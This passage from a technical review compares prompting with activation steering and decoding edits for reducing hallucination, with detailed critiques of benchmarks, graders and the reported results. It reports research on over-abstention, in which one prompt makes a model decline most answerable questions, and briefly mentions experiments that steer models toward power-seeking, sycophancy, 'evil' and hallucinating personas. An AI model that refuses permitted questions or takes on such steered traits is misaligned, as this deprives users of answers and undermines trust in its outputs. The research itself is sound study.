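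Fix B could also be combined with abstention. A program could withhold the 400 Fix B answers it rated least likely to be correct. If more than 250 of those were wrong, the remaining 600 would contain fewer errors than Fix A's answers.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison to analyse TruthRL, a retraining method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. On average, the original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL's models declined. The figure was 84.6% for a program that left the original model unchanged and withheld answers when repeated samples disagreed in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain, and its remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

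The value of Fix B also depends on the model's initial accuracy. If a stronger model got 900 of the 1,000 questions right and the repair and harm rates stayed at 20% and 5%, the fix would correct 20 answers and break 45. At these rates, the fix raises accuracy only if the model starts below 80%.

### What TruthfulQA measures

Much of the evidence for truthfulness steering, including the results for Inference-Time Intervention and SPACE, comes from the benchmark introduced in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). To make the questions hard, Lin, Hilton and Evans removed drafts that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. The score therefore measures resistance to common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, and is not an error rate for ordinary questions.

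In the open-ended version, the model writes an answer and a grader judges whether it is true and whether it is informative. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is true but uninformative. The best model in 2021, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues found that different prompts significantly changed the share of true answers but not the share that was both true and informative, so the better prompts seem mainly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones.

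The multiple-choice version uses answers that Lin and colleagues wrote. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any of the four or five wrong ones. MC2 is the total probability the model gives to the true answers, divided by the total it gives to the true and false answers together. Neither score measures what the model would write in its own words.

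Many people have since changed the test to show the model all the options and ask it to pick one. Several of the wrong options are often paraphrases of each other, so a model can do well by choosing the odd one out. To address this, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, introduced a version with one true and one false answer per question. It argued that earlier scores were probably still valid, because nearly all models did better with two options than with the full list. This is weak evidence, since a random guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or six.

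The new version has a different flaw in that the style of an answer hints at whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of style, such as an answer's length and its number of negations. Without access to the questions, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Part of this gap is natural, because "No" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception.

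The flaw matters for steering because researchers often build the steering direction from the same kind of answer pairs they test on. A direction that merely made the model favour answers beginning with "No" would raise the multiple-choice score. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 of 790 pairs and brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance. The ranking of 14 models stayed much the same on the smaller set, so the flaw may affect comparisons between models less than it affects tests of steering.

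In the question-answering part of HaluEval, another widely used benchmark, the style classifier scored even higher, at 0.973, where 0.5 is chance. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Chen and colleagues' sparse autoencoder features scored 0.93 on HaluEval. If the features were classifying the benchmark's own answers, the researchers would need to rule out answer length as the explanation for that score.

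TruthfulQA also has only 817 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. A gain of one or two points is therefore hard to distinguish from chance unless the researcher compares the answers question by question.

### More useful answers and more false ones

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, shows how much the choice of score matters. It is a decoding method from 2023 that leaves the prompt and the activations alone and changes how the program picks each token. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, convert the activations of both the final layer and an earlier layer into token probabilities, and score each token w by

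log q_final(w) − log q_early(w)

The earlier layer is the one in a preselected range whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability in the final layer are eligible. If the question is about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" may be about equally probable in both layers, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in the final one. The subtraction then raises the score of "Olympia" relative to "Seattle".

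The table shows results on open-ended TruthfulQA for LLaMA-33B. Contrastive decoding is a related method that subtracts the predictions of a smaller model instead of those of an earlier layer. The middle two columns are calculated from the published shares.

| LLaMA-33B | True and informative (%) | True but uninformative (%) | False (%) | "I have no comment" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 31.7 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
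| DoLa | 49.1 | 7.3 | 43.6 | 8.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | 36.7 | 44.8 | 18.5 | 62.7 |

With DoLa, the share of true and informative answers rose from 31.7% to 49.1%, while the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The model stopped saying "I have no comment" to most of the questions it had declined with ordinary decoding. For example, it had declined to say what effects red shoes have, but with DoLa it replied that they make it harder to hide, which the grader marked as false.

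Chuang and colleagues prefer DoLa because it has the highest combined score, but that score doesn't penalize false answers. If uninformative answers count as abstentions and each false answer loses p points, contrastive decoding scores higher than DoLa when p exceeds about 0.5, and even ordinary decoding does when p exceeds about 2.9.

The size of the gain also depends on how researchers combine the judgments of whether an answer is true and whether it is informative. Chuang and colleagues' figures are consistent with counting the answers that were both, which gives a gain of 17.4 points. Multiplying the overall share of true answers by the overall share of informative ones, as Li and colleagues did, would give 43.1 before the fix and 52.1 after it, a gain of 9 points. The same model's multiple-choice scores moved in opposite directions, with MC1 falling from 31.7 to 30.5 and MC2 rising from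 49.5 to 62.3.

### Errors by the grader

With ordinary decoding, the model answered "I have no comment" to 38.1% of the questions, but only 31.0% of its answers counted as uninformative. The grader, a version of GPT-3 trained for the task, apparently rated some of these non-answers as informative.

Large tests usually need automatic grading. The simplest method checks whether an answer exactly matches the reference text, so it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Language models are better at grading reworded answers, but *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that they tend to accept too many wrong answers when they have no reference answer.

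The reliability of models as graders varies with the task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model and a human annotator agreed on 98–100% of answers to factual questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, agreement was 88.3%, and nearly all the disagreements were correct answers that the model had marked wrong. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, the model graded more leniently than people did. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.44 for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

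Grading errors can distort repair and harm rates more than they distort accuracy. Suppose a fix rewords every answer in the 1,000-question example without changing which ones are correct, and the grader misgrades a random 5% of answers each time. Accuracy stays the same, but about 48 answers appear to change from wrong to right and about 48 from right to wrong. The fix then seems to have a repair rate of 12% and a harm rate of 8%.

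The grader's errors may also be systematic. If an edit makes answers longer or more hesitant and the grader scores that style higher, the edit will appear to improve accuracy. People can check for this by grading a sample of answers from both versions without knowing which version produced them, with extra attention to the answers that changed.

The measured gain also depends on what counts as a correct answer. A response with the right name but an invented date is correct if only the main answer counts, but wrong if every claim must be correct. In a test that Huang reviews, giving GPT-4 search results raised accuracy by 47.0 points under the stricter rule and by 31.4 points under the looser one.

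### Looking for side effects

An edit intended to make a model's answers truthful may also affect its arithmetic, its style or how often it refuses requests. Researchers use several kinds of test to look for these effects.

To measure how a fix affects general knowledge and reasoning, researchers run ordinary benchmarks with and without it. Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. DoLa raised LLaMA-33B's score from 69.9% to 72.1% on StrategyQA and from 33.8% to 35.5% on GSM8K. Contrastive decoding lowered the scores to 66.7% and 28.4%, a decline that its TruthfulQA results don't show.

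Cross-entropy on ordinary text can reveal general damage to a model, as it did for Inference-Time Intervention. But it averages over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a model could get much worse at names and dates with little change in the average.

**Fluency.** An edited model may repeat itself, switch languages or produce stray characters. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so they added a repetition penalty.

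An edit that encourages abstention might also make the model refuse a harmless request, such as "How do I kill a frozen process on my computer?" Testing for this requires harmless requests, including some with alarming words. For questions about documents, Huang recommends pairs in which one question has an answer in the document and the other doesn't. A model that declines both has become more cautious but no better at recognising what it can answer.

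A fix can make a long answer more accurate while reducing the number of correct claims in it. A biography with 20 claims, 15 of them correct, is 75% accurate. If a fix shortens it to eight claims, seven of them correct, accuracy rises to 87.5%, but the number of correct claims falls from 15 to seven. Evaluations of long answers should therefore report the number of correct claims as well as the percentage.

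All of these results depend on the strength of the edit, so a fair comparison tests the methods at the same level of side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did for steering directions.

### What each method requires

Methods also differ in the access, data and computing time they need. The table combines Huang's comparison with the measured delay for DoLa. It leaves out the questions with known answers that every method needs for the final test.

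| Method | Access to the model | Preparation | Extra work per question | Available to a customer of a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or worked examples | Text | Trying out wordings or examples | A longer prompt | Yes |
| Draft, check and revise | Text | Writing the prompts | Several more requests | Yes |
| Confidence threshold in outside software | Text | Questions with known answers to set the threshold | One or more requests | Yes |
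| Context-aware decoding | Probabilities for all tokens | Little | A second prediction for every token | Rarely |
| DoLa | Predictions from earlier layers | Choosing a range of layers | 1–8% more time per token | No |
| Activation steering | Activations | Contrasting examples, then choosing layer and strength | Almost none | No |
| Editing a single feature | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | Finding and testing the feature | Little | No |

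Activation steering takes little compute to run, but setting it up can take a lot. Testing a single direction at 32 layers and 10 strengths on 200 questions requires 64,000 answers. Chuang and colleagues reduced this kind of search by having DoLa select the earlier layer automatically for each token, which left two to four settings to test instead of 16 to 40.

In a large search, the best-scoring setting will look several points better than no edit on 200 questions by chance, even if none of the settings has a real effect, so the final test needs new questions. The same applies when a developer tries 50 prompt wordings and reports the best one. A comparison between editing and prompting is fair only if both get a similar number of attempts and the same labelled examples.

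With prompting, by contrast, the user usually pays for extra tokens and waits longer for every reply. Telling the model that it may decline to answer adds a few tokens, but Chain-of-Verification with three separate check questions needs six requests.

A customer of a closed model can supply instructions, examples, search results and questions with known answers, and can pay for extra requests. The customer's software can also withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold. The customer can use steering only if the provider offers it as a setting.

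Testing requires much less access. A customer can measure coverage, both error rates, and repair and harm rates from the text of the answers. This works for any fix, including one that the provider applies internally, if the provider lets the customer turn it off for comparison. Cross-entropy is harder to obtain because it requires the probability the model gave to each token of an existing text.

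## Which works better when both are tried on the same task?

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 each test prompts and internal edits on the same models and the same task. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to make models decline questions that have no valid answer. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to make answers to TruthfulQA questions true. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) test whether the model works a chosen subject, such as baseball, into its answers, not whether the answers are true. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) trains an edit to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations.

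Prompts usually beat simple edits in these tests, but edits trained or tuned on many examples often matched or beat prompts. Only the TRACESTEER tests check answers to factual questions against known answers, so the other results are at best indirect evidence about factual accuracy.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison meets five conditions:

1. Researchers put similar effort into both methods.
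2. The questions in the final test played no part in choosing the settings or the wording.
3. Both methods answer the same share of questions or cause the same side effects.
4. The prompt is a strong one. In Moon's tests, versions of one abstention rule produced abstention rates from 9% to 91%, so a single untested wording is poor evidence about prompting in general.
5. One condition uses the prompt and the edit together, since a developer with access to the activations can do both.

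Most of the teams kept their final test data separate from the data they used for training or choosing settings. The main exception is Jørgensen and Hansen, who adjusted their method of choosing features on some of the data they report results for. The table covers the other conditions.

| Paper | Effort on the edit | Effort on the prompt | Same coverage or side effects? | Both together? | What the test measures |
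|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasanov and colleagues | Up to 216 settings per benchmark | One wording | No | Yes | Declining defective questions |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRACESTEER) | Training on 572 questions | Worked examples, no instruction | No | No | True answers |
| Wu and colleagues | 14 strengths per subject | One prompt per subject, written by a model | No | No | Mentioning a subject |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 20 strengths per feature | One prompt per subject, written by a model | No | No | Mentioning a subject |
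| Heyman and Vandeputte | Training for each behaviour | Existing prompts | In the personality tests | In the format tests | Subjects, personality traits and formats |

### Declining questions about images

Hasanov and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that reads images as well as text. To find features for their edit, they built 25,000 multiple-choice questions about images, 20,000 of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions came with the wrong image, asked about an absent object, contained a false assumption or left the right answer out of the options. Every question had an "Unanswerable" option.

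They kept the questions that the model handled correctly and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active when it abstained or when it answered. The edit uses the top three of each kind:

h′ = h + g × α × (v_abstain − v_answer)

Here v_abstain and v_answer are the sums of the three directions of each kind, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The program sets g from the activity of the abstention features at the last token of the prompt. It applies 88% of the full edit when that activity is at the average for unanswerable questions, and 12% when it is at the average for answerable ones. The program edits the activations at every prompt token, including image tokens, but not at answer tokens.

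The competing prompt instructs the model not to guess and to reply "unanswerable" if a key object is missing, the question makes no sense, or the answer requires knowledge not in the image.

Hasanov and colleagues compared feature editing with prompting on two benchmarks, UNK-VQA and MM-UPD. Each UNK-VQA question has four options, including "Unanswerable". MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and a pair counts as correct only if the model answers the first and declines the second. Its three parts cover cases where the right answer is missing from the options, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the image.

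The table gives percentages. The harmonic mean of two accuracies a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either is low. The last row shows a simpler method that withholds answers the model gave a low probability.

| LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B | UNK-VQA: answerable, right | UNK-VQA: unanswerable, declined | UNK-VQA: harmonic mean | MM-UPD pairs: answer missing | MM-UPD pairs: options don't fit | MM-UPD pairs: image doesn't fit |
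|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Edit | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |
| Prompt and edit | 4.0 | 95.8 | 7.6 | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 |
| Unlikely answers withheld | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 |

On UNK-VQA, the edit has the best harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. With the prompt, LLaVA got only 6.1% of the answerable questions right, although random guessing would get 25%. The prompt has a higher plain average of the two accuracies, 50.0 compared with 40.9 for the edit. But a model that always chose "Unanswerable" would also average 50, so the plain average isn't a better guide.

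On MM-UPD, the prompt beat the edit in two of the three parts and averaged 46.8% of pairs right, compared with 44.4% for the edit. The 95% intervals overlap (45.8–50.4 for the prompt and 38.4–46.9 for the edit), so the difference in averages could be due to chance. Hasanov and colleagues write that the edit improved on the prompt in all three parts, but their own table contradicts this. An appendix table also labels the edit's MM-UPD figures as results with the abstention prompt switched on, so they may not show the effect of the edit alone.

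Hasanov and colleagues also say that the prompt increased abstention on answerable questions. The LLaVA results are consistent with this. Besides the collapse on UNK-VQA, the prompt lowered accuracy on the answerable MM-UPD questions by 5 to 13 percentage points, while the edit lowered it by about one point.

### Comparing the methods at the same refusal rate

The prompt made LLaVA decline far more often than the edit did, so the UNK-VQA result doesn't show which method is better at choosing what to decline. The appendix to Hasanov and colleagues' paper allows a rough check because it includes a much simpler method at several settings. This method adds a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option just before the model picks an answer.

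| UNK-VQA, LLaVA | Answerable, right (%) | Unanswerable, declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, strength 7 | 29.5 | 54.4 |
| Constant of 2 | 29.4 | 53.8 |
| Constant of 5 | 9.2 | 88.4 |
| Prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 |
| Constant of 7 | 0.8 | 99.2 |

A constant of 2 performs nearly the same as the edit at strength 7. At the published strength of 5, the edit has a small advantage of about 1.5 points on answerable questions. The prompt falls between the constants of 5 and 7, about where a constant of 6 would probably fall. So the prompt and the edit seem to offer roughly the same trade-off on this benchmark. The prompt scores badly because it pushes LLaVA much further towards declining to answer, and a gentler prompt might have matched the edit.

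Hasanov and colleagues got a similar result in another test, where they reworded the "Unanswerable" option as "The image does not provide enough information". Without any edit, LLaVA then got 32.9% of the answerable questions right and declined 46.1% of the unanswerable ones. The harmonic mean of these figures is 38.4, almost the same as the edit's 38.7. The paper prints 34.8, which doesn't match those accuracies. With the edit added, the accuracies were 25.6% and 63.0%. Their harmonic mean is 36.4, but the paper prints 38.4.

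Either the accuracies or the means are misprinted. If the accuracies are right, rewording one option worked about as well as the edit, and combining the two gave a worse result than rewording alone.

The edit does more than make "Unanswerable" more attractive. When the question didn't fit the image, the model got 57.6% of the MM-UPD pairs right with the edit, compared with 39.6% with a constant of 1, the value Hasanov and colleagues report in their main comparison. The choice of features also matters, since editing randomly selected features left the UNK-VQA harmonic mean at 35.6, close to the 35.2 without an edit.

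### A second model, with images and with text

The prompt barely reduced accuracy on answerable questions for Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller model. Accuracy fell from 43.4% to 43.0% on UNK-VQA and by less than one point in each part of MM-UPD. The share of unanswerable MM-UPD questions that the model declined rose by 3 to 19 points. The complaint that the prompt makes a model refuse everything applies much more to LLaVA than to Qwen.

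With Qwen, the edit still did better than the prompt. Its harmonic mean on UNK-VQA was 39.6, compared with 23.7 for the prompt, and it got an average of 53.8% of MM-UPD pairs right, compared with 46.3%. Using both raised the MM-UPD average to 55.6%, but the model reached 55.7% without either when a program withheld answers whose token probabilities were widely spread, a sign of uncertainty.

Hasanov and colleagues also tested Qwen on text, using three sets of maths problems from AbstentionBench. The table gives the averages.

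| Qwen3.5-2B, maths problems | Answerable, right (%) | Unanswerable, declined (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Prompt | 67.5 | 82.4 | 74.2 |
| Edit | 69.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 |
| Prompt and edit | 50.7 | 93.2 | 65.7 |
| Answers with low token probabilities withheld | 68.9 | 84.9 | 76.1 |

The edit's advantage over the prompt is clearest here. With the edit, the model correctly answered more of the answerable problems and declined more of the unanswerable ones, so a difference in how many problems it attempted can't explain the result.

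The difference might arise because more effort went into the edit than the prompt. Hasanov and colleagues took the features from a collection of 40,000 maths problems, half of them unanswerable. The prompt was the one for images with "image" changed to "text", so it still included an instruction to decline if "a key object is missing", which is odd for maths. The steered runs also used a different system prompt by default, left over from the search for features, so the gain may not come entirely from the edit.

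The edit didn't help on every dataset. Hasanov and colleagues report that a simple baseline beat it on MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. The prompt did even worse, lowering the harmonic mean from 61.1 to 51.6.

In most of these tests, the model has to detect a flaw in the question, the image or the options. A model could become very good at this and still hallucinate facts, such as an author's birthplace.

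### True answers from a diffusion language model

The TRACESTEER tests are closer to the problem of hallucination. They use two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and predicts all of them at once, rather than writing from left to right. It keeps its most confident predictions, blanks out the rest and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

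A fixed steering vector applies the same push throughout, although the draft changes at every step. TRACESTEER computes a new push each time:

h′ = h + γₜ × Δₜ

One network calculates Δₜ, the push at step t, from the current activations and the previous draft. Another sets the push's strength, γₜ, from the step number and the language model's uncertainty about the previous draft. Zhang and colleagues trained both networks on 572 TruthfulQA questions with their best reference answers, and left the language model's weights unchanged.

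The table compares TRACESTEER with contrastive activation addition (the fixed edit based on a difference of means) and with a prompt containing worked examples. "True × informative" is the combined score for written answers.

| Method | LLaDA: MC1 | LLaDA: true × informative | Dream: MC1 | Dream: true × informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22.13 | 40.31 | 24.59 | 34.67 |
| Worked examples | 30.32 | 35.84 | 31.14 | 29.00 |
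| Fixed steering vector | 23.77 | 42.21 | 25.40 | 40.35 |
| TRACESTEER | 43.44 | 51.25 | 36.88 | 48.65 |

Which method works better depends on whether the model has to rank given answers or write its own. When LLaDA ranked given answers, the examples raised its MC1 score by 8.19 points, while the fixed vector raised it by only 1.64. When it wrote its own answers, the examples lowered the combined score by 4.47 points and the vector raised it by 1.90. Dream showed the same pattern.

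The test set has only 122 questions, so the percentage differences represent few questions. On MC1, LLaDA got 27 questions right with no change, 29 with the vector and 37 with the examples. It wrote 60 true answers with no change, 61 with the vector and 55 with the examples. A score near 50% here has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so we can't conclude from the written answers that the vector works better than the examples.

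One possible reason for the split is that the examples show the model how TruthfulQA's true answers are worded. This would make similar wording more probable and could raise MC1 without making the model more truthful. Namjoo and colleagues found that style alone separates many of the benchmark's true answers from its false ones. TRACESTEER could have benefited in the same way, since its training answers come from the same source. But style less plausibly explains why the grader rated 70 of its written answers true.

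TRACESTEER's lead over the other two methods isn't a fair measure of editing against prompting, because its networks for LLaDA have about 269 million weights of their own, while the examples had to fit into a prompt. It would be better to compare TRACESTEER with the same model retrained on the same 572 answers. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test a prompt telling the model to be truthful or to admit doubt, or a combination of examples and an edit.

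The scores on other benchmarks should be treated with similar caution. LLaDA's accuracy on MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects, rose from 63.9% to 85.2% with worked examples and to 95.1% with TRACESTEER. The model is unlikely to have learned that much from a few hundred questions. The prompt is written for a single-letter answer, but the program scores the full text of each option. Examples or training with full-text answers would reduce this mismatch without adding knowledge.

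The older test by Li and colleagues gave the opposite result for written answers. LLaMA-7B scored higher on TruthfulQA with worked examples than with Inference-Time Intervention, and highest with both. Across the two sets of results, neither simple edits nor worked examples did consistently better on this benchmark.

### Making a model mention a subject

AxBench covers far more cases. Wu and colleagues took 500 subjects from the labels of sparse autoencoder features at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The model received ordinary instructions and had to bring the subject into its response. A language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the subject, following the instruction, and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a response that mentions the subject but is gibberish gets zero.

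Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.894, compared with 0.239 for the difference of means, 0.165 for sparse autoencoder features and 0.098 for probe directions. In direct comparisons across subjects, the prompt had a 94.5% win rate against the sparse autoencoder feature, with ties counted as half a win.

The prompt did better even though the steering methods got more tuning. For each subject, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half, while they gave the prompt a single attempt. With every steering method, stronger steering made the responses less relevant to the instruction, which limited how much a higher strength could help.

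Poor feature labels are a more plausible explanation for the edit's weak results. Wu and colleagues relied on automatic descriptions of the features, which they acknowledge are often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to choose features more carefully in Gemma 2 9B. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by subject, and matched each tag to the feature whose activity best predicted it. They also removed features that seemed unlikely to influence the output, and set the strength of the edit separately for each feature.

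Features chosen this way scored much higher than those in AxBench. With tags from several of the sites, they came close to the published score for LoRA, a light form of retraining. That score is for Wu and colleagues' subjects, though, and the Stack Exchange tags may be easier. The features' scores may also be somewhat too high, because part of the tuning used seven of the 11 sites and one of the two layers in the results. The prompt also did better with the tags and stayed ahead of the features overall, although the gap almost closed when Jørgensen and Hansen counted only whether the subject was present. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, useful for research but less so in products.

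These experiments show that prompting is a good way to change what a model talks about. They don't test whether what it says is true, so a response that mentions baseball in every paragraph can get full marks even if all its dates are wrong.

### An edit that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte began with a different question, which is what a prompt does to the activations. They let a model respond with a steering instruction in the prompt, then ran the same response through the model again without the instruction. For each token, the difference between the two activations is the effect of the prompt:

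Δ = h_with − h_without

This difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same push everywhere, so it disturbs many tokens that the prompt leaves almost alone. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the token:

h′ = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × z

Here z is the steering direction, and the learned values w and b determine how much of it each token gets. If h·w + b is −0.5, the program adds nothing to the token's activations, and if it is 1.5, the program adds 1.5 × α × z. In the version that worked best on AxBench, the program edits every layer, and training makes the edited activations as similar as possible to those the prompt produces.

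The table compares AxBench scores for the subjects taken from layer 20. The first three rows are Wu and colleagues' results.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained edit in all layers, same push for every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained edit in all layers, push varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

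The token-by-token edit beats the prompt on both models, but its lead on the larger one is small, and on the smaller one the responses became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. A trained edit in all layers that applies the same push to every token nearly matches or beats the prompt, so most of the improvement over older edits comes from training and editing every layer. Varying the push adds a little more. Both trained edits used 72 training examples per subject, while the prompt used none.

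Heyman and Vandeputte ran a better-matched comparison on three personality traits from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for steering a model toward a trait. Because stronger steering makes responses less coherent, they set the strength of each edit so that its responses were as coherent as the prompt's. The usual edit, a difference of means applied at one layer, scored between 29 and 35 out of 100 for showing the trait in three models, while the prompt scored 72 to 96. The token-by-token edit scored 84 to 96, slightly ahead of the prompt in two models and 12 points ahead in Qwen2.5 7B.

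Heyman and Vandeputte steered the models towards "hallucinating", one of three traits, and measured how strongly the responses showed it. The published score averages this trait with the other two, "evil" and "sycophantic". A method that is good at making a model invent facts may not make it more accurate when used in the opposite direction. It might stop the model inventing some facts, but the model would still need to find the right answer or decline to give one.

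An edit that imitates a prompt probably shares most of the prompt's limits. In Llama 3.2 3B, the edit for sycophancy produced activations closer to the original prompt's than paraphrases of that prompt did, starting about a third of the way up the model. An edit trained to imitate prompts for accuracy could reproduce their effect without using space in the prompt. But when no prompt gets the model to state a fact correctly, as with confabulations, the edit has no successful example to imitate.

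### Using a prompt and an edit together

Combining the two helped most in tests of format. Heyman and Vandeputte used IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows an instruction, such as writing in a given number of sections. To test the edit alone, they left the instruction out of the prompt. They edited a single layer, at a strength fixed in advance. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the instruction. The last column shows the change in a 100-point coherence score when they used the edit with the prompt instead of the prompt alone.

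| Model | Prompt | Edit | Both | Change in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 | −2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 | −4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 | −6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 | −0.2 |

The models followed the instruction 7 to 24 points more often with the prompt and edit combined than with the prompt alone, even though the edit alone was weaker than the prompt in three of the four models. This is a good reason to test the combination, since testing the two methods only separately would have suggested dropping the edit.

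In Dr. No, Hasanov and colleagues got mixed results from the same combination. It was their best condition for LLaVA on MM-UPD, with an average of 49.2% of pairs right. On UNK-VQA and the maths problems, it did worse than making no change.

The difference may come from how the tests are scored. Following a format instruction more closely is always better, so adding an edit that pushes the same way as the prompt can only help, apart from the loss of coherence. Declining more often is better only when the question is unanswerable. Once the prompt has made the model decline 94% of unanswerable questions and most answerable ones, an edit that pushes it further towards declining does harm.

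In that situation, a developer would want the edit to work in the opposite direction and restore some of the lost answers. Hasanov and colleagues searched only positive strengths, so they could not have found such a setting. A fair test of the combination would choose the strength with the prompt already in place and allow negative values.

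## What else does an internal edit change, and can the damage be limited?

Heyman and Vandeputte had to limit the strength of their edits because stronger ones made the responses less coherent. Edits can also lower a model's mathematics scores, make it overlook facts in the prompt and worsen answers that were already correct. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit this damage, with mixed results.

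### Why an edit spills over

One cause is that directions overlap. At most 3,584 directions can be at right angles to each other in Gemma 2 9B's activations, so many of the 131,072 features in Chen and colleagues' dictionary must overlap. Adding αv to an activation changes its component along another feature's direction f by

α × (f·v)

Suppose we steer a model towards truthful answers along the direction v = (0.8, 0.6), and another feature has the direction f = (0, 1). Each unit of steering strength then raises that feature's component by 0.6. If the feature is associated with formal writing, the steering may also make the answers more formal.

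Later layers also take the whole activation as input, so a change meant for one computation enters many others. In each attention head, for example, the model computes a query from the current token's activation and compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much attention each one gets. An edit that makes an answer more truthful may also change which parts of the question the model attends to.

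Ordinary steering also edits the model's internal features on questions it would have answered correctly, where the edit can only leave the answer unchanged or make it worse.

### Losses in mathematics and reasoning

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured these side effects in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They steered the model towards truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each goal, they chose the steering strength that had the greatest effect on the target behaviour. They then tested the edited model on four unrelated benchmarks: IFBench (following precise instructions), ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

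The table gives the combined TruthfulQA score for truthful and informative answers, followed by the score on each unrelated benchmark. Query steering adds a difference of means to the queries in every attention head. The last three methods are designed to limit side effects.

| Method (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
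| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 66.8 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| CAST (edits only some inputs) | 58.2 | 18.2 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 |
| SADI (adapts the edit to the input) | 75.9 | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| SKOP (protects attention) | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

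Contrastive activation addition raised the TruthfulQA score by about 31 points. It also reduced accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag to roughly the level of random guessing among four options, and the model solved less than a fifth as many mathematics problems as before.

These figures probably overstate the harm from careful steering towards truthfulness. Luo and colleagues chose the steering strengths without regard to side effects, so weaker steering would have done less harm. Each benchmark score is also an average over the four steering goals, so the table doesn't show how the truthfulness edit alone affected mathematics. They also applied Inference-Time Intervention to every attention head, which Li and colleagues had found worked much worse than editing a selected few.

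### Losses in speech recognition

When OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, is given traffic noise or music, it sometimes writes a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. This error is more like misreporting a source document than getting a fact wrong, such as a birth date, but it allows a clear test of an edit's side effects, because researchers can check whether the edited model still transcribes real speech.

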